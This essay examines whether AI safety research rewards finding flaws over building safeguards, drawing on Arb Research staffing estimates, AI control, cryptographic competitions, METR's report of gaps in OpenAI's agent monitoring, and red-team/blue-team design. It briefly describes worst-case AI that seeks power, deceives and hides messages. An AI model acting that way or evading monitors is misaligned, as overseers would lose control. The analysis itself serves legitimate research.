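One person who used to post ideas for solving alignment had the opposite complaint, that hardly anybody would criticise those ideas. The writer offered $1,000 to anyone who could change their mind, and nobody took up the offer. The writer's explanation was that people will admire whoever solves alignment, but finding a flaw annoys the builder and shows little talent, since most proposals are supposedly easy to break. Critics therefore tend to say that a plan won't work but not how it would fail. A security specialist replied that Yudkowsky had built much of his reputation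 by breaking other people's proposals, and that computer security has prizes and public rankings for people who find flaws.

Both complaints could be right, because they concern different kinds of criticism. A field can easily have too many brief objections to well-known projects and too few careful accounts of how an unknown person's plan would fail. A brief objection may take an hour to write and have hundreds of readers, while a careful account may take a week and have one. For its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research searched for critiques of about 70 lines of research and found technical ones "somewhat rare", though it warned that its search had probably missed many.

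It also matters who researchers criticise. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers were too afraid to criticise powerful people in public, and gave the leaders of AI companies the benefit of the doubt for years. His best evidence is that he had voted strongly against an old post about the field's reluctance to challenge AI companies, as he found when he recently reread it. He thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

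Ngo also gives a reason to doubt that more building is always better. He argues that researchers at AI companies used safety arguments to justify work that mainly made AI more capable. For example, a colleague defended WebGPT, a system that let a model browse the internet, as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, whose work at OpenAI Ngo criticises, disputes part of this history and thinks that training on human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT's impact. Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. But if it has, harsher criticism would have done good by crowding out some building.

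John Wentworth complains that the field rewards easy work, whether that work is building or breaking. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, realises she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another field. Bob works on debate between AIs and produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

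An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year funders renew 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. After three years, about one person is still working on the hard problems and 51 on the easy ones. This would happen even if only the hard problems mattered. Wentworth accepts that his model doesn't show whether the easy problems are the wrong ones. He mostly assumes they are, and apologises to researchers for speculating about their motives.

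Red-teaming fits his description well, because a successful attack is a tangible result that a newcomer can produce in a few months. A small defence that works on a small model also fits it well.

All these accounts come from people describing their own communities, and none measures status. They are good evidence that builders and critics can both feel unappreciated, but poor evidence about which group is actually unappreciated.

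### Where people work

Arb's review roughly estimates the full-time staff working on most lines of research and guesses how difficult an alignment problem each line is meant to handle. In its worst case, AI systems commonly seek power, can deceive people without practice and can hide messages in ordinary text. In its mildest case, which the entries call "average", deception is hard for a model and its written reasoning reflects what it is doing. The pessimistic case lies between these two.

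Adding up the entries gives these totals:

| Case the research is meant for | Lines of research | Estimated full-time staff | Largest line of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 | More than 1,050 | Improving models by adjusting their outputs (more than 500) |
| Pessimistic | 19 | 230–660 | Finding concepts inside a model (50–100) |
| Worst | 18 | 230–700 | Working out how networks compute their answers (100–200) |
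| Mixed or varying | 12 | 130–340 | Two kinds of interpretability research (30–60 each) |

The totals leave out five lines of research for which Arb gives no staffing estimate.

Worst-case research has clearly not taken over the field, since even its highest total is well below the lowest total for average-case research. However, nearly half of that lowest total comes from companies' post-training teams, and much of their work also makes the products more useful. Without those teams, the lowest average-case total is about 550, and the two groups could be the same size.

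Preparing for the worst case is also different from looking for flaws. The largest worst-case effort is an attempt to understand neural networks, while Arb labels red-teaming as average-case work. A better comparison is between evaluation and everything else. Arb lists 12 kinds of evaluation, including red-teaming, with at least 360 staff between them. That is 22% of the lowest total for the field, or 32% excluding the companies' training teams. Many of these people measure what models can do rather than attack safeguards, so the share who mainly look for flaws is probably smaller.

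Control is tiny by comparison, since Arb estimates that between 5 and 50 people work on it full-time, which is at most about 3% of the field. Buck Shlegeris and Wentworth were arguing about whether control deserved as much as 20% of safety research effort. By these figures its share was well below that, and it was far from crowding out other research. Control is also hard to classify as building or breaking, because a control evaluation needs both a blue team and a red team.

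Arb estimates that at least 100 staff work on red-teaming and at least 100 on safeguards such as filters and monitors, but it lists more than 50 publications and other outputs for red-teaming and only six for safeguards. Some of the red-teaming papers also propose defences, but someone who knew the field only from its papers would still think that far more people were breaking safeguards than building them. One likely reason is that an attack is enough for a complete paper, while a good safeguard often becomes part of a product and the company keeps the details private.

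These figures are very rough. Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, were not specialists in most of the subjects, and used only public information. They asked ten friends to review the draft and then 50 technical researchers to check their own areas quickly. Even so, one organisation complained that three of the works listed under its name did not exist. The same person can appear under several lines of research, so the totals count some people more than once. The review also leaves out computer security and most work on misuse, where many people build defences and many others attack them.

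We also can't infer a trend from the review's length. It has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before, but Arb says part of the increase came from searching harder.

The estimates cover the year to November 2025. Arb thought the field was growing by about 20% a year, which would have given control between 6 and 60 full-time staff by late 2026. Control may have grown faster than that, since 200 people came to the control conference in April 2026, but many of them probably spend most of their time on something else.

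The figures are weak evidence against crowding out, since most of the estimated staff are not evaluators. But they show only how many people do each kind of work, not what those people would otherwise be doing. Employing a hundred red-teamers takes away from building if they would otherwise have built safeguards, but not if they would have worked on advertising software.

### What happens after someone finds a flaw

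Cryptographers hold public competitions in which breaking designs clearly helps building. When the US standards agency NIST held one for the cipher now called AES, it accepted 15 designs in 1998, cut them to five in 1999 and chose the winner in 2000. Entrants had a strong reason to attack each other's designs. Bruce Schneier, for example, helped design Twofish, one of the five finalists, and helped break Magenta, a rival that was eliminated.

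When an attack breaks a design in such a competition, NIST can drop that design and still have others to choose from. Failed attacks help the builders whose designs survive, since they can point to the efforts of skilled rivals and not just to their own tests. But nobody broke any of the five AES finalists, so NIST also compared how fast they were and how well they ran on small devices.

Surviving scrutiny also doesn't guarantee that a design is sound. In 2022, after SIKE had spent more than four years in NIST's later competition for quantum-resistant designs, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke a version of it in about an hour on a single processor core. As with HAWK, the discovery did little harm because the competition had delayed any reliance on the design.

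AI companies usually lack these advantages. A cryptographic design is public and stays the same while people attack it, whereas a company may keep its safeguards secret and change its model every few months. Cryptographers mostly agree on what counts as a break, because designers state how much computation an attack should need. Above all, NIST can wait for years and choose the best of several designs. A company often has one set of safeguards around a model that its staff already use, and a successful attack does not automatically take that model out of use.

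In research on image classifiers, outside researchers kept breaking published defences and gave clear advice on how to test them. Developers still went on making similar mistakes, and no organisation required them to learn from the earlier failures.

Finding a flaw can still lead to a repair without a competition. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had used to monitor its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since widened that system's coverage. Supporters of outside testing hope for this outcome, but one case cannot show how often it happens. OpenAI had also agreed to the testing, and companies that invite criticism are probably more likely than others to act on it.

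### When a test rewards the builder

A red-team test can reward building if the blue team has a chance to respond. Suppose the red team's attacks succeed 20% of the time. If the exercise ends there, the red team can publish its result, but the blue team has only a failure to show for its work. If the blue team can repair its safeguards and the success rate falls to 4% in a second round, both teams have helped make the system harder to attack.

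The second round has to include new attacks, because blocking the old ones is only ordinary paranoia. Suppose the old attacks now fail every time. If new ones still succeed 18% of the time, the repair has achieved very little, but if they succeed only 4% of the time, the blue team has probably fixed something more general.

If organisers reward the blue team for each repair, it gains by leaving some easy holes in the first version and fixing them later. Rewarding a low attack success rate in the final round is safer. But a blue team could reach a rate of zero by blocking everything the model does, so organisers should also require the model to complete, say, 95% of the useful work it could do without the safeguards.

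Both teams also need to agree on the rules in advance, so that the red team cannot win with an attack that breaks them and the blue team cannot dismiss a successful attack as unrealistic.

The red team needs a reason to work on good designs as well as bad ones. If it gets credit only for breaking things, it will prefer the weakest proposals, which need its attention least. The writer who could not find critics suggested regular tournaments and a public ranking showing how many days each proposal had gone unbroken. Tournaments would help, but the ranking has the same weakness as the $1,000 offer. Nobody claimed the money, which could mean that the ideas were sound or that nobody had looked at them closely. A ranking should therefore record how many hours skilled people have spent attacking each proposal, because surviving those hours is much better evidence that a proposal is sound than the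 number of days it has gone unbroken.

Larger prizes can attract those visitors. If nobody claims one, the red-teamers' failed attempts are still useful evidence for the builder. Organisers could pay red-teamers for a good record of what they tried, even if they find no flaw.

These rules work best for safeguards people can test today. A theory about how to align a superintelligence has no success rate to lower, and its critics can offer only arguments. Builders of such theories may have good reason to feel they can never win, and a better tournament would not help them much.

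### What data would settle the matter

Researchers could test the claim about status with a hiring experiment. They would show AI safety employers and funders pairs of fictional applicants who differed only in their main achievement, where one had broken a safeguard and the other had built one. If they clearly and repeatedly preferred the applicant who broke a safeguard, that would support the claim. Making the two achievements equally impressive would be hard, but independent experts could rate them first to help match them.

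Comparing forum votes on critical and constructive posts would take less work, but it would measure what readers enjoy, which may have little to do with who gets a job.

To find out whether criticism takes people away from building, funders could ask the people they support what they did before and what they would otherwise be doing. Suppose a new red-teaming programme recruits 40 people. If 30 left projects where they were building safeguards, the programme has crowded out building, but if those 30 came from ordinary software jobs, it has mostly made the field larger. Funders should ask again after two years, because some people who start by breaking safeguards will go on to build better ones. They could also look into abandoned projects to find out whether criticism was the reason people stopped, and whether the critics were right.

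The claim that little improves after someone finds a flaw may be the easiest to check. Companies could keep a register of when each flaw was reported, when it was repaired, if ever, and whether the repaired safeguard withstood new attacks. If companies repaired 80% of serious flaws within three months and most repairs held, looking for flaws would be an efficient way to build. If they repaired only 20%, hiring more red-teamers would mainly lengthen the list, and the money would do more good spent on repairs. Companies have an obvious reason not to publish unrepaired flaws, but they could release each entry after a delay, as people in software security often do.
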